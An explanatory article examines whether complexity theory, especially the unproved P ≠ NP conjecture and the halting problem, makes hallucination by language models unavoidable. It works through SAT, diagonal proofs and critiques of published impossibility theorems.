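# Does computational complexity make hallucination in language models unavoidable?

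## What P, NP and hallucination mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Researchers say it hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood as fact. In several theoretical papers, researchers claim to prove that language models must hallucinate. Some of the proofs rest on P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture about how much time computers need to solve certain problems. Other researchers trace hallucination to facts missing from the training text and to tests that reward guessing.

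Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an everyday example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Suppose a language model is given a logic puzzle in which a host wants at least one of Ann, Ben and Cal at dinner. If Ann comes, Cal must come; if Cal comes, Ben must come; and if Ben comes, Ann must come. The model answers, "Invite Ann and Cal." This is wrong because Cal can't come without Ben. The host can only satisfy every rule by inviting all three.

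The question is whether complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, explains either error. The two seem to have different causes. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by thinking harder, because the information is missing, whereas the dinner puzzle contains everything a solver needs except the computation. Kalai and colleagues make a related distinction between "extrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, and "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the user's own prompt. Their example of the intrinsic kind is a request to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7.

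A model can make mistakes on problems that are computationally easy, such as counting the letters in a word, which takes a single pass. The dinner puzzle is also easy with three guests, and complexity theory becomes relevant only when the guest list grows long. Whether a mistake on the long version counts as a hallucination is disputed, since some formal papers apply the term to any output that differs from a mathematically fixed correct answer.

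### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole text $w_1 \dots w_n$ is then the product of the separate steps:

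$$p(w_1 \dots w_n) = p(w_1)\, p(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}).$$

Because each token is drawn at random, a model can give three different dates when asked the same birthday question three times. Kalai and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over whole texts also determines a distribution of continuations for each opening. Producing text one token at a time, much as people speak one word at a time, is therefore not a defect in itself.

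Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text, so that its probabilities approximate those of the text. This produces a base model, which continues a document in a likely way. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into one that answers questions, for instance by adjusting it towards replies that human raters prefer. Developers often also try to reduce hallucination at this stage.

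Many current models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. On the dinner puzzle, a model might write out each possible guest list and test it against the rules. The model runs once more for each extra token, so a longer chain of thought gives it more computation as well as a place to keep partial results.

For complexity theory most of this detail drops out. A prompt goes in, text comes out, and the machine takes some number of steps in between. If no procedure of any design can do a task within that number of steps, then no language model can. (The random draws complicate this slightly. Software that always picks the likeliest token makes the model an ordinary deterministic algorithm.)

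### A puzzle worked by hand

Write A for "Ann comes", B for "Ben comes" and C for "Cal comes". The host's rules become a logical formula:

(A or B or C) and (not A or C) and (not C or B) and (not B or A)

The rule "if Ann comes, Cal must come" has turned into "not A or C", because the only way to break it is for Ann to come without Cal. Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment gives every letter the value true or false. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Three letters allow eight assignments:

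| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | satisfies all four clauses |
| true | true | false | breaks (not A or C) |
| true | false | true | breaks (not C or B) |
| true | false | false | breaks (not A or C) |
| false | true | true | breaks (not B or A) |
| false | true | false | breaks (not B or A) |
| false | false | true | breaks (not C or B) |
| false | false | false | breaks (A or B or C) |

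The model's reply, Ann and Cal without Ben, is the third row. The top row is the solution, and anyone who has it can check it by finding a true term in each of the four clauses. This confirms that a solution exists without looking at the other seven rows.

Now suppose the host adds that the three guests must not all come, which is the clause (not A or not B or not C). The top row now fails, so the formula has no satisfying assignment. No single row proves this, but one can check all eight or use a short argument. The three "if" rules mean that either all the guests come or none do, the first clause requires at least one to come, and the new clause rules out all three coming. Nobody knows whether every formula without a solution has a comparably short proof, and most complexity theorists suspect that some do not.

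The table doubles with each new guest. Thirty guests give about a billion rows, and a hundred give roughly $10^{30}$. A machine that tested a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all, although it could still test any one row almost instantly. Other methods are often much faster than the table on the formulas that arise in practice, but nobody has found one that is fast on every formula.

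The search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, described in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, shows the same asymmetry. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units in March 2003, and anyone with the data could add up its length. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. Closing the remaining gap of 69 units, less than 0.01%, took until May 2004 and proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

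### The classes P, NP and co-NP

A decision problem is an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of the same form, called instances. SAT, short for satisfiability, asks whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, and every possible formula gives one instance. Restricting the answers to yes or no loses little, because a fast method for deciding SAT could also be used to find an actual guest list. One could fix Ann's value, ask whether the rest still has a solution, change the value if it does not, and move on to Ben.

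An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of length $n$ grows no faster than $n^k$, for some constant $k$. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for "efficiently solvable". A running time of $n^{100}$ would be useless, but the definition separates methods that scale from methods like the eight-row table.

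NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have short proofs, called certificates, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and for the question "is there a tour within this budget?" it is such a tour. The definition also requires that no certificate can establish a false yes (Eurasia Review). NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve a problem in polynomial time can confirm a yes answer without a certificate.

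NP requires short, checkable proofs only for *yes* answers. The class co-NP contains the problems whose *no* answers have such proofs. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in co-NP, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. It is also unknown whether NP and co-NP are the same class, though they must be if P equals NP.

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, the question of whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can be reduced to SAT. The formula has three letters for each country, standing for "red", "green" and "blue", and a clause requiring at least one of them to be true. For each border, it has three clauses that prevent the two countries from both being red, both being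 green or both being blue. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the map has a colouring. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 letters and 410 clauses, which software can write out at once. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore also provide a fast way to decide whether three colours are enough for a map.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. In the proof, a formula describes each step of a program that checks certificates, and the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some certificate makes the program accept. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes another NP-complete problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which is to find 300 Facebook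 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody has a method much faster than trying all the groups. He counts tens of thousands of problems equivalent to this one, so a fast way to solve any of them would give a fast way to solve them all.

### What P ≠ NP asserts

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Because SAT is NP-complete, this is equivalent to the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT correctly on every formula.

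The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns the worst case. It allows an algorithm to be fast and right on nearly all the formulas people care about, provided it is slow or wrong on rare others. How hard a typical formula is remains a separate question. The conjecture also concerns inputs that grow without bound. For formulas up to any fixed length, somebody could in principle store all the answers in an enormous table and look them up, so P ≠ NP implies nothing about a particular formula, or about formulas of up to a thousand letters. Researchers solved the Swedish tour, for example, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

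Accounts of hallucination theorems often confuse "hard" with "uncomputable". A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm solves it on all inputs, even with unlimited time and memory. SAT may be hard, but it is computable, because going through the table of assignments always gives the right answer eventually. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. H's answer about whether D stops when given its own text would then be false, so H cannot exist.

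Faster computers and longer chains of thought may help with hard problems, but they cannot make an uncomputable problem computable. The two kinds of problem are easy to confuse because "NP-hard" means only "at least as hard as everything in NP", which includes the uncomputable halting problem. The proof that the halting problem is uncomputable fits in a paragraph, but nobody has proved P ≠ NP in more than half a century. As an anonymous reader commented under Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), it is much easier to show that no algorithm will ever succeed than to show that none will succeed in polynomial time.

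Fortnow's post explains why P ≠ NP is hard to prove. A fast algorithm need not search for anything. For all anyone knows, he wrote, one could find large groups of mutual friends by computing certain numbers from the friendship table (its eigenvalues) and comparing those at prime positions in the list. That method does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out along with infinitely many others, including ones nobody has thought of.

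### Where the conjecture stands

P ≠ NP was still unproved in early December 2026, after an autumn in which AI companies had announced proofs of other famous conjectures. On 3 December, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, described P versus NP as an open question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) a day later. The update covers claimed solutions to two other prize problems, the Riemann Hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, but none for P versus NP.

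On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT whose clauses have three terms each. Its worst-case running time grows more slowly than any exponential, which contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The running time is still not polynomial, so the result does not settle whether P = NP. Growth can be faster than polynomial without being exponential. For example, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ outgrows every polynomial but grows far more slowly than $2^n$. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech report of 30 October, proof-checking software had verified a slightly weaker version of the result, and the two researchers who formulated the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review. It is therefore no longer safe to take "SAT is hard" to mean that SAT needs exponential time.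 The new algorithm seems unlikely to change practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of it would ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Determinants are easy to compute even for large tables, but the new proofs conclude that permanents are not if only addition and multiplication are allowed. P versus NP doesn't have that restriction, because it concerns every possible computer program. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper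 as resolving "the latter problem [VP versus VNP], but not the former [P versus NP]". It adds that software had verified the proof but, by the company's account, no human mathematician had yet done so.

Opinion among specialists has barely moved. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the 3-SAT algorithm had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the VP ≠ VNP proofs had raised it to 96. He thought that a proof of P ≠ NP itself might follow within days or might take a year or more. In June, Fortnow expected no proof in his lifetime, and in December he still advised readers not to expect one soon. Such forecasts deserve modest weight, because Fortnow admitted in November that he had failed to foresee AI systems finding proofs at all within five years. For now, any theorem about language models that assumes P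 ≠ NP depends on a statement that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

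## The argument from P ≠ NP that a language model must err

If P ≠ NP, any language model that always answers yes or no in polynomial time must be wrong about some logical formula. The argument for this uses no facts about neural networks or training text. It treats the model as a program with a time limit and shows that such a program could be free of errors only if P equalled NP.

### The argument step by step

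Assume that the software always picks the likeliest token, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The argument then has five steps:

1. The model answers in polynomial time. For some constant $k$, it finishes its reply to any prompt of length $n$ within roughly $n^k$ steps.
2. When a user asks whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, the model always answers yes or no.
3. If all those answers were right, the model would be a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, so SAT would be in P.
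4. Since SAT is NP-complete, P would then equal NP.
5. But P ≠ NP.

It follows that the model gives the wrong answer for at least one formula.

The argument assumes the time limit, the forced answer and the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The rest follows from the definitions and from Cook and Levin's proof that SAT is NP-complete. A few lines of code can turn the model into an algorithm for SAT by pasting a formula into a prompt, running the model and reading off the yes or no. The prompt is longer than the formula by a fixed number of characters, so the procedure still runs in polynomial time.

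The argument doesn't depend on how the model works internally, so better training or a cleverer design cannot avoid its conclusion without changing one of the assumptions. For the same reason, the argument isn't specific to language models. It applies equally to a conventional SAT solver that must stop and answer after $n^3$ steps, and to a one-line program that always prints "no".

### From one error to infinitely many

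If P ≠ NP, the model must be wrong about infinitely many formulas. A single wrong answer would hardly matter, because a developer could correct it, and the proof uses the same idea of correcting errors.

Suppose that a model $M$ is wrong about only finitely many formulas. We can write a program $M'$ that contains a list of these formulas with their right answers. If $M'$ receives a formula in the list, it gives the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs $M$ and repeats $M$'s answer. Then $M'$ is right about every formula.

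Searching the list takes at most about $m \times L$ comparisons of single characters, so the total running time is at most roughly

$$mL + n^k.$$

The numbers $m$ and $L$ do not depend on the input, so $mL$ is a constant. With a million exceptions of up to 10,000 characters each, the search takes at most ten billion comparisons, even for an input a trillion characters long. A computer can do that in seconds. $M'$ therefore runs in polynomial time and decides SAT without error, which would make P equal to NP. So if P ≠ NP, the list of errors cannot be finite.

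This proof works even if nobody knows what is on the list, because P is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and $M'$ would exist even if no one could ever write it down. *Alchemistry of the P versus NP question* treats as folklore the result that, if P ≠ NP, an algorithm for SAT that fails once fails infinitely many times. *Resource Bounded Unprovability of Computational Lower Bounds* contains a formal version, in which P equals NP exactly when some polynomial-time machine is right about 3-SAT on every input from some point onwards. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain a stronger result, that P would equal NP even if the number of errors at each input length stayed below some polynomial.

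There are only finitely many formulas of any given length, so an infinite set of errors must include arbitrarily long formulas. It need not include short ones, so a model could be right about every formula of up to a million characters without contradicting the theorem.

A developer can remove any finite number of a model's errors by storing the correct answers or retraining the model. Errors are still unavoidable in the sense that the result is another polynomial-time program, so the proof applies to it too, and it has infinitely many errors of its own.

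### How Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli apply the argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply this reasoning to language models and name P ≠ NP as an assumption. They begin with a ground-truth function, which assigns each question its one correct answer. They say a model hallucinates if, no matter how many training examples it has seen, it still gets at least one of infinitely many questions wrong, whether or not the wrong answer sounds plausible.

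Their main theorems do not need P ≠ NP, because they construct a ground-truth function to disagree with the models. The conjecture comes in afterwards, in a table of problems that they call "hallucination-prone". Three of the entries for polynomial-time models carry P ≠ NP as an "extra assumption":

| Problem | Question | Why the table includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Subset sum | Do some of these $n$ integers add up to $q$? | NP-complete |
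| SAT | Does some assignment make this formula true? | NP-complete |
| Entailment in propositional logic | Is the second formula true whenever the first one is? | co-NP-complete |

An example of subset sum is choosing from the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 to reach a given total. Choosing 3, 5 and 14 gives 22, but no selection gives 16. Four numbers allow only 15 selections, and each additional number roughly doubles the count. The problem is hard only if the numbers can have many digits, because for small numbers a program can keep a table of all the totals it can reach.

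Entailment is the closest of the three to what people ask of a chatbot, because it is the question of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. In the dinner puzzle, the host's rules entail "Ann comes", since the only guest list that satisfies them includes her. Here the *no* answers have short certificates, because an assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false shows that the conclusion does not follow.

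For these entries, Xu and colleagues cite the problems' known complexity and rely on a general rule that a model will hallucinate on any problem it cannot compute. They do not write out a proof, but the missing steps are easy to supply. The proof for SAT also works for subset sum. A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when it entails a contradiction such as "A and not A", so a model that was always right about entailment could decide SAT if a programmer swapped its yes and no answers, and P would then equal NP.

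Xu and colleagues apply this argument to real systems by stating, without derivation, that all existing language models run in polynomial time. They add that making a model larger does not change this. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer compares every token with the others, so the work in a layer grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Going from 20 layers to 100 multiplies the total work by five, but it still grows roughly with the square of the length. More training data changes the numbers stored in the model but not the steps it performs on them. Xu and colleagues treat a combination of several models as one larger model, so combining models does not help either.

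They say that no number of added layers will remove hallucination on ground-truth functions that take exponential time to compute. SAT may not be such a function, particularly if OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 survives review. But the reasoning does not require exponential time. If P ≠ NP, SAT takes more than polynomial time, and adding layers to a polynomial-time model still does not give it enough time.

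An appendix to the same paper, on what models *can* learn, also uses a finite table of stored answers. Xu and colleagues define a function that returns the stored answer for any question in the training set and the model's own output for every other question. This is enough to correct a finite number of mistakes, but SAT has infinitely many formulas and a training set covers only some of them.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the table as a whole that people should always scrutinise a model's answers about mathematics and logic. This is sensible advice, but the three entries that assume P ≠ NP give it little support. The word "prone" suggests that errors are common, whereas the proof guarantees only that they exist, perhaps on formulas that nobody will ever write down. The paper's experiments cover listing strings, comparing items in an unfamiliar ordering and picking out a character from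 a string, but none of the three problems above, so they do not show that errors on those problems are common. Xu and colleagues also describe computational complexity as only one of many reasons for hallucination, and note that imperfect training data can cause errors on easy tasks.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not identify a formula that any particular model gets wrong, nor could it identify one that every model gets wrong. For any formula, either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no is right, and both programs are extremely fast. Hence, as *Alchemistry of the P versus NP question* notes, there is no single "hard instance" of SAT if P ≠ NP, only an infinite set of formulas that is hard as a whole. Each model has its own errors, and the theorem allows two models to have none in common.

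The proof gives no error rate either. In fact, a program can be almost always right about an NP-complete problem without doing any work. Take an NP-complete problem whose inputs are strings of $n$ zeros and ones, and add $n$ more zeros to the end of each, which gives strings of length $N = 2n$. Most strings of length $N$ do not end in that many zeros. Suppose that the new problem counts all of those as yes, and keeps the original answer for the rest. It is still NP-complete, because the original questions are all still there. But a program that always says yes can be wrong only about strings with the right ending, so its error rate is at most

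$$\frac{2^{N/2}}{2^N} = 2^{-N/2}.$$

At a length of 200, that is less than one error in $10^{30}$ strings. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) includes this calculation and describes another NP-complete problem on which a program that rejects everything is almost never wrong. These problems are artificial, and the same program does very badly on an ordinary set of satisfiable formulas. But P ≠ NP is consistent with both rare and frequent errors, so a user cannot infer from it how often to expect a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues list measuring this risk for real-world problems among their open questions.

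Getting an error rate requires a different kind of assumption. Kalai and colleagues, whose main explanation of hallucination is statistical, also derive errors from the security of encryption. If an encryption scheme is secure, an efficient program fails to decipher typical messages, not just a few rare ones. A model that has to say what such a message means will therefore be wrong with a calculable probability. The security of encryption is an assumption of average-case hardness, which nobody knows how to derive from P ≠ NP.

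The argument also leaves open which kind of error the model makes. A false yes tells the host that some guest list works when none does, and a false no tells the host that none works when one does. The always-yes program makes only the first error, and the always-no program makes only the second.

A developer can limit the errors to false noes by placing any model inside a program that checks its work. Given a formula, the program settles the guests one at a time according to the model's yes-or-no answers, then tests the complete assignment against every clause. It says yes if the assignment passes and no otherwise. The program asks one question per guest and makes one quick check, so it still runs in polynomial time, and it never says yes when no solution exists. If P ≠ NP, it must therefore say no to infinitely many formulas that do have a solution.

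### Where each premise is open to dispute

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The model answers in polynomial time. | Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, and a long enough chain of thought could exceed any polynomial. |
| It always answers yes or no. | It could say "I don't know". |
| If it were always right, it would be a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT. | This requires one fixed program for inputs of every length, and answers that do not depend on random draws. |
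| P ≠ NP. | Nobody has proved it. |
| A wrong answer is a hallucination. | In everyday use the word means a plausible falsehood stated as fact, which may not cover a failed calculation. |

The argument depends on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP, and Fortnow wrote in his June 2026 post on Computational Complexity that the field has no viable approach to the problem. Theorists cannot even show that no algorithm solves SAT in time proportional to the square of the input length, which he considers a far easier question. He also pointed out that simulation and diagonalisation, the methods behind the halting-problem proof, are known not to settle P versus NP. Xu and colleagues use diagonalisation for their main theorems, so they cannot simply extend those proofs to SAT to avoid assuming P ≠ NP.

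### Other arguments from hardness

Most later papers on unavoidable hallucination do not start from P ≠ NP. The one closest to the P ≠ NP argument is *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), which argues that a model must fail at any task that needs more computation than the model performs. It relies on the time hierarchy theorem, a proved result that programs with more time can solve more problems. It also uses the word "hallucination" more broadly than Xu and colleagues do, counting answers that happen to be right even though the model did not carry out the task correctly.

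One of their examples does involve an NP-hard problem. An AI agent claims to have found the shortest route through a set of cities, and a second agent has to check the claim. Sikka and Sikka calculate that comparing the route with every alternative would mean examining about $10^{17}$ routes for just 20 cities, and conclude that the second agent cannot do it. But they reach that number by excluding shortcuts such as precomputed bounds. Researchers proved that Helsgaun's Swedish tour was the shortest, even though comparing routes one at a time would have been hopeless. The example therefore shows only that one method of checking is slow. Showing that every method is slow would require assuming P ≠ NP or something stronger, because a polynomial-time check would exist if P equalled NP.

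*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a forum post, argues from NP-hardness to a different conclusion. Its author expects that even a superhuman AI will lack efficient solutions to NP-hard problems. This claim is about computing time, and a system that takes a very long time, or settles for a reasonably good solution, need not say anything false. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, a reader questioned the evidence for P ≠ NP, and the author agreed that there was considerable mathematical uncertainty.

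Other papers replace hard problems with uncomputable ones. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) starts from the halting problem, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives infinitely many failures from problems that no algorithm can solve. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, gives the simplest version, which he describes as already standard. If no algorithm can decide a set of yes-or-no questions, then any computable system that must answer yes or no to all of them gets at least one wrong. This argument has the same form as the one from P ≠ NP, with "computable" in place of "polynomial-time" and an uncomputable problem in place of SAT. It needs neither a time limit nor an unproved conjecture, but it doesn't apply to SAT, which a computer can always solve eventually.

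## Arguments that do not depend on P ≠ NP

Most of the best-known proofs that language models must hallucinate have little to do with how long a computation takes. Xu and colleagues prove their three main theorems by using the models' own answers to construct a set of correct answers that every model gets wrong at least once. A few results concern running time, but they use problems that mathematicians have already proved to be hard.

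### An answer key built from the models' answers

According to Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues, for any collection of models that a program could list one after another, there is a computable ground-truth function about which every model in the collection is wrong at least once. The polynomial-time models are such a collection, because a program can list every possible program paired with every possible polynomial time limit.

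A model changes as it trains, so the list has to include each model before training, after one example, after two, and so on. Xu and colleagues combine these states into a single list that begins with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one example, model 2 untrained, model 1 after one example, and model 0 after two. Every state of every model appears at some finite position. They also number all possible questions, starting from 0.

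The result is an infinite table with a row for each state and a column for each question. Its top corner might look like this, with invented answers:

| | Legs on a spider? | Days in a week? | Sides of a hexagon? | Planets in the Solar System? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **8** | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| State 1 | 6 | **7** | 6 | 9 |
| State 2 | 8 | 5 | **6** | 8 |
| State 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | **8** |
| Key for Theorem 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
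| Key for Theorem 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The key for Theorem 1 adds one to each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold. State 0's answer about spiders therefore differs from the key, as does state 1's answer about the week, and every later state is wrong about the question with its own number. This method is called diagonalisation. The halting-problem proof, in which program D does the opposite of whatever H predicts, also uses it.

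The models train on examples from the key, and the key depends on the trained models, but the construction avoids circularity by settling the questions in order. The state in row $k$ was trained on at most $k$ examples, all of them answers to questions before question $k$, and these are already in the key when question $k$ is settled.

Theorem 2 strengthens the result from one error to infinitely many. The answer to question $k$ must now differ from the answers of all the states from 0 to $k$, for instance by being one more than the largest. In the table this changes only the last column, where state 1 had matched the first key by answering 9. State $i$ is now wrong about every question from question $i$ onwards, so it can be right about only finitely many questions. This is stronger than the theorem, which states only that each state makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable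 but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses the same construction for a similar theorem.

This method fails for yes-or-no questions, since no answer differs from both "yes" and "no". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* tries to avoid this problem by contradicting only one model on each question. For question $k$, it picks the model whose number is the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$. That remainder is always $k$, so the printed proof contradicts each model on only one question. Taking the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would repair the proof, because it would then contradict every model on infinitely many questions.

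Theorem 3 covers every computable model, meaning any program that always answers eventually. No program can list all of these models and nothing else. If one could, the diagonal key would be computable, so it would appear on the list and have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues therefore take one model at a time, list only its training states, and build a key for that model, rather than one key for a whole list of models as in Theorem 1.

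### Whether real questions have such a key

State 0 answered all four questions correctly by ordinary standards. It fails only because the answer key gives nine as the number of legs on a spider. The theorems guarantee that some function disagrees with the model, but not that this function gives the true answers to questions people ask.

Xu and colleagues reply that their result covers every computable model, whatever its design, training or prompt. They add that their formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world either. The claim about models is correct, but it doesn't show that real questions have the answer key used in the proof. If the correct answers are fixed in advance and computable, some program gives all of them. An appendix to the same paper also proves that, for any list of ground-truth functions that a program can produce, some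 model can learn each of them without hallucination from finitely many examples.

Theorem 1 gives a single key that defeats all polynomial-time models. That key cannot be computed in polynomial time, since otherwise a polynomial-time model could reproduce it. For these models, the theorem is therefore about running time and is close to the time hierarchy theorem that Sikka and Sikka use.

The reply is stronger if a model is supposed to learn whatever rule its examples follow. Xu and colleagues give a more natural example, about orderings such as film rankings or the dates of events. Suppose a model has seen how the first 100 films in a ranking compare, and a user asks whether one new film comes before another. The proof places both new films after the first 100, in whichever order makes the model's answer wrong. The resulting ranking is ordinary, and the model fails because it has no information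 about the new films, not because rankings are hard to compute. As with a question about a stranger's birthday, "I don't know" would be an honest answer.

A few real questions have a correct answer that depends on the reply. If a model is asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and may say only yes or no, either answer is false. People face the same problem, and anyone allowed to reply in a full sentence can point it out. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* gives a less convincing example, in which a model is asked for a sentence that it is incapable of generating. This request has no correct answer, whereas the diagonal theorem assumes that every question has at least one. The paper counts a refusal as a failure, although the model would be right to say that the task is impossible.

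### Arguments from the halting problem

A program either stops or runs forever, regardless of a model's output. Arguments from the halting problem therefore compare a model's answers with real facts, so the objection about nine-legged spiders doesn't apply to them.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* proves that any computable model does badly on infinitely many halting questions. It measures hallucination by how little probability the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is $p$, the measure is $-\ln p$, which is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as $p$ shrinks. Suppose that the measure stayed at or below some limit $\tau < \ln 2$ for all but finitely many programs. For those programs

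$$p \ge e^{-\tau} > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If a model gave the right answer more than half the probability for all but finitely many programs, one could decide the halting problem. A table would correct the answers for the exceptions, as in the proof of infinitely many errors on SAT, and for every other program one would choose the answer with more than half the probability. Deciding the halting problem is impossible, so there must be infinitely many exceptions. Because the proof uses probabilities, it also works for models that draw their answers at random. But under this measure "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, because it gives no probability to the right answer.

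Xu and colleagues list another uncomputable problem, entailment in first-order logic. First-order logic adds "every" and "some" to the "and", "or" and "not" of the dinner puzzle.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that users naturally ask questions of this kind, such as whether a loop in their code will terminate. They do, but the theorem concerns all possible programs, and a particular user's loop may be easy to settle. Real computers also have limited memory. A machine with $m$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^m$ states, so within $2^m$ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, one can therefore always find out whether it stops. This may take far too long in practice, but the obstacle is again running time rather than uncomputability.

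Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of producing an answer, from collecting training data to checking the finished text, has some chance of causing a hallucination. Their central argument is that a language model can simulate any program, so no general method can decide whether a model will ever stop writing. They infer that a model can't compute in advance what it will write, and that it could therefore write anything, including something false.

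Unpredictable output is not necessarily false. A model could simulate a program, write "2 + 2 = 4" after each step, and stop if the program stops. No general method can predict how long its output will be, yet every line is true. Predictable output can also be false, as with a program that always prints "Paris is in Spain". Deployed models also do stop, because software ends the text at a stopping token or after a fixed number of rounds, as Xu and colleagues note.

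Banerjee and colleagues also argue that the "needle in a haystack" problem, finding a particular fact in a body of data, is undecidable (uncomputable). They treat the model as a program and ask whether it accepts *only* the correct string. Their proof assumes that any method for answering this question could also be used to determine whether a program accepts a given string at all. But a program that accepts both "red" and "blue" accepts "red" without accepting only "red", so the method would give the wrong answer. The proof would work if the program were first altered to reject every other string, a technique the paper uses later. Even then, the result is about predicting what arbitrary programs do, whereas a computer can find a known sentence in a finite document by reading through it once.

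Two other parts of their case depend on unusually broad definitions of hallucination. In the first, a model states that there are true facts outside its training data. They call this a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the training data verifies it. In the second, which concerns fact-checking, they count any output that differs from an ideal model's by even one character as a hallucination, so a correct answer in different words would qualify.

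*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, interprets their argument as mainly about detecting hallucinations with limited access to the truth. That is a fairer description of what the halting problem can support. No program can check every possible claim about whether programs stop, but this doesn't imply that a model will make false claims.

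### Whether retrieval can act as an oracle

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a given kind in a single step, even if no program can answer them all. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* uses this idea to describe retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The abstract in the AAAI conference proceedings, published in March 2026, claims that retrieval offers an "absolute escape" from the limits on ordinary models.

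According to the supporting theorem, there is a ground-truth function on which any ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle never does. The proof starts with a question to which the ordinary model answers $y$. It sets the oracle's reply to "The answer is not $y$" and defines the correct answer as whatever the oracle replies. The ordinary model is then wrong, while the model with the oracle is always right because it copies the reply that defines the correct answer. The proof does not show how anyone could obtain such an oracle.

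A document store can't do what this oracle does. It is a finite collection of text that a program can search, so a model with a store is still a computable system, and the halting-problem theorem applies to it as it does to the model alone. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical description of a computer. The paper's reason for dismissing bigger models, that "A larger Turing Machine is still a Turing Machine", also applies to adding documents. People can keep adding answers to the store, but they have to work them out first.

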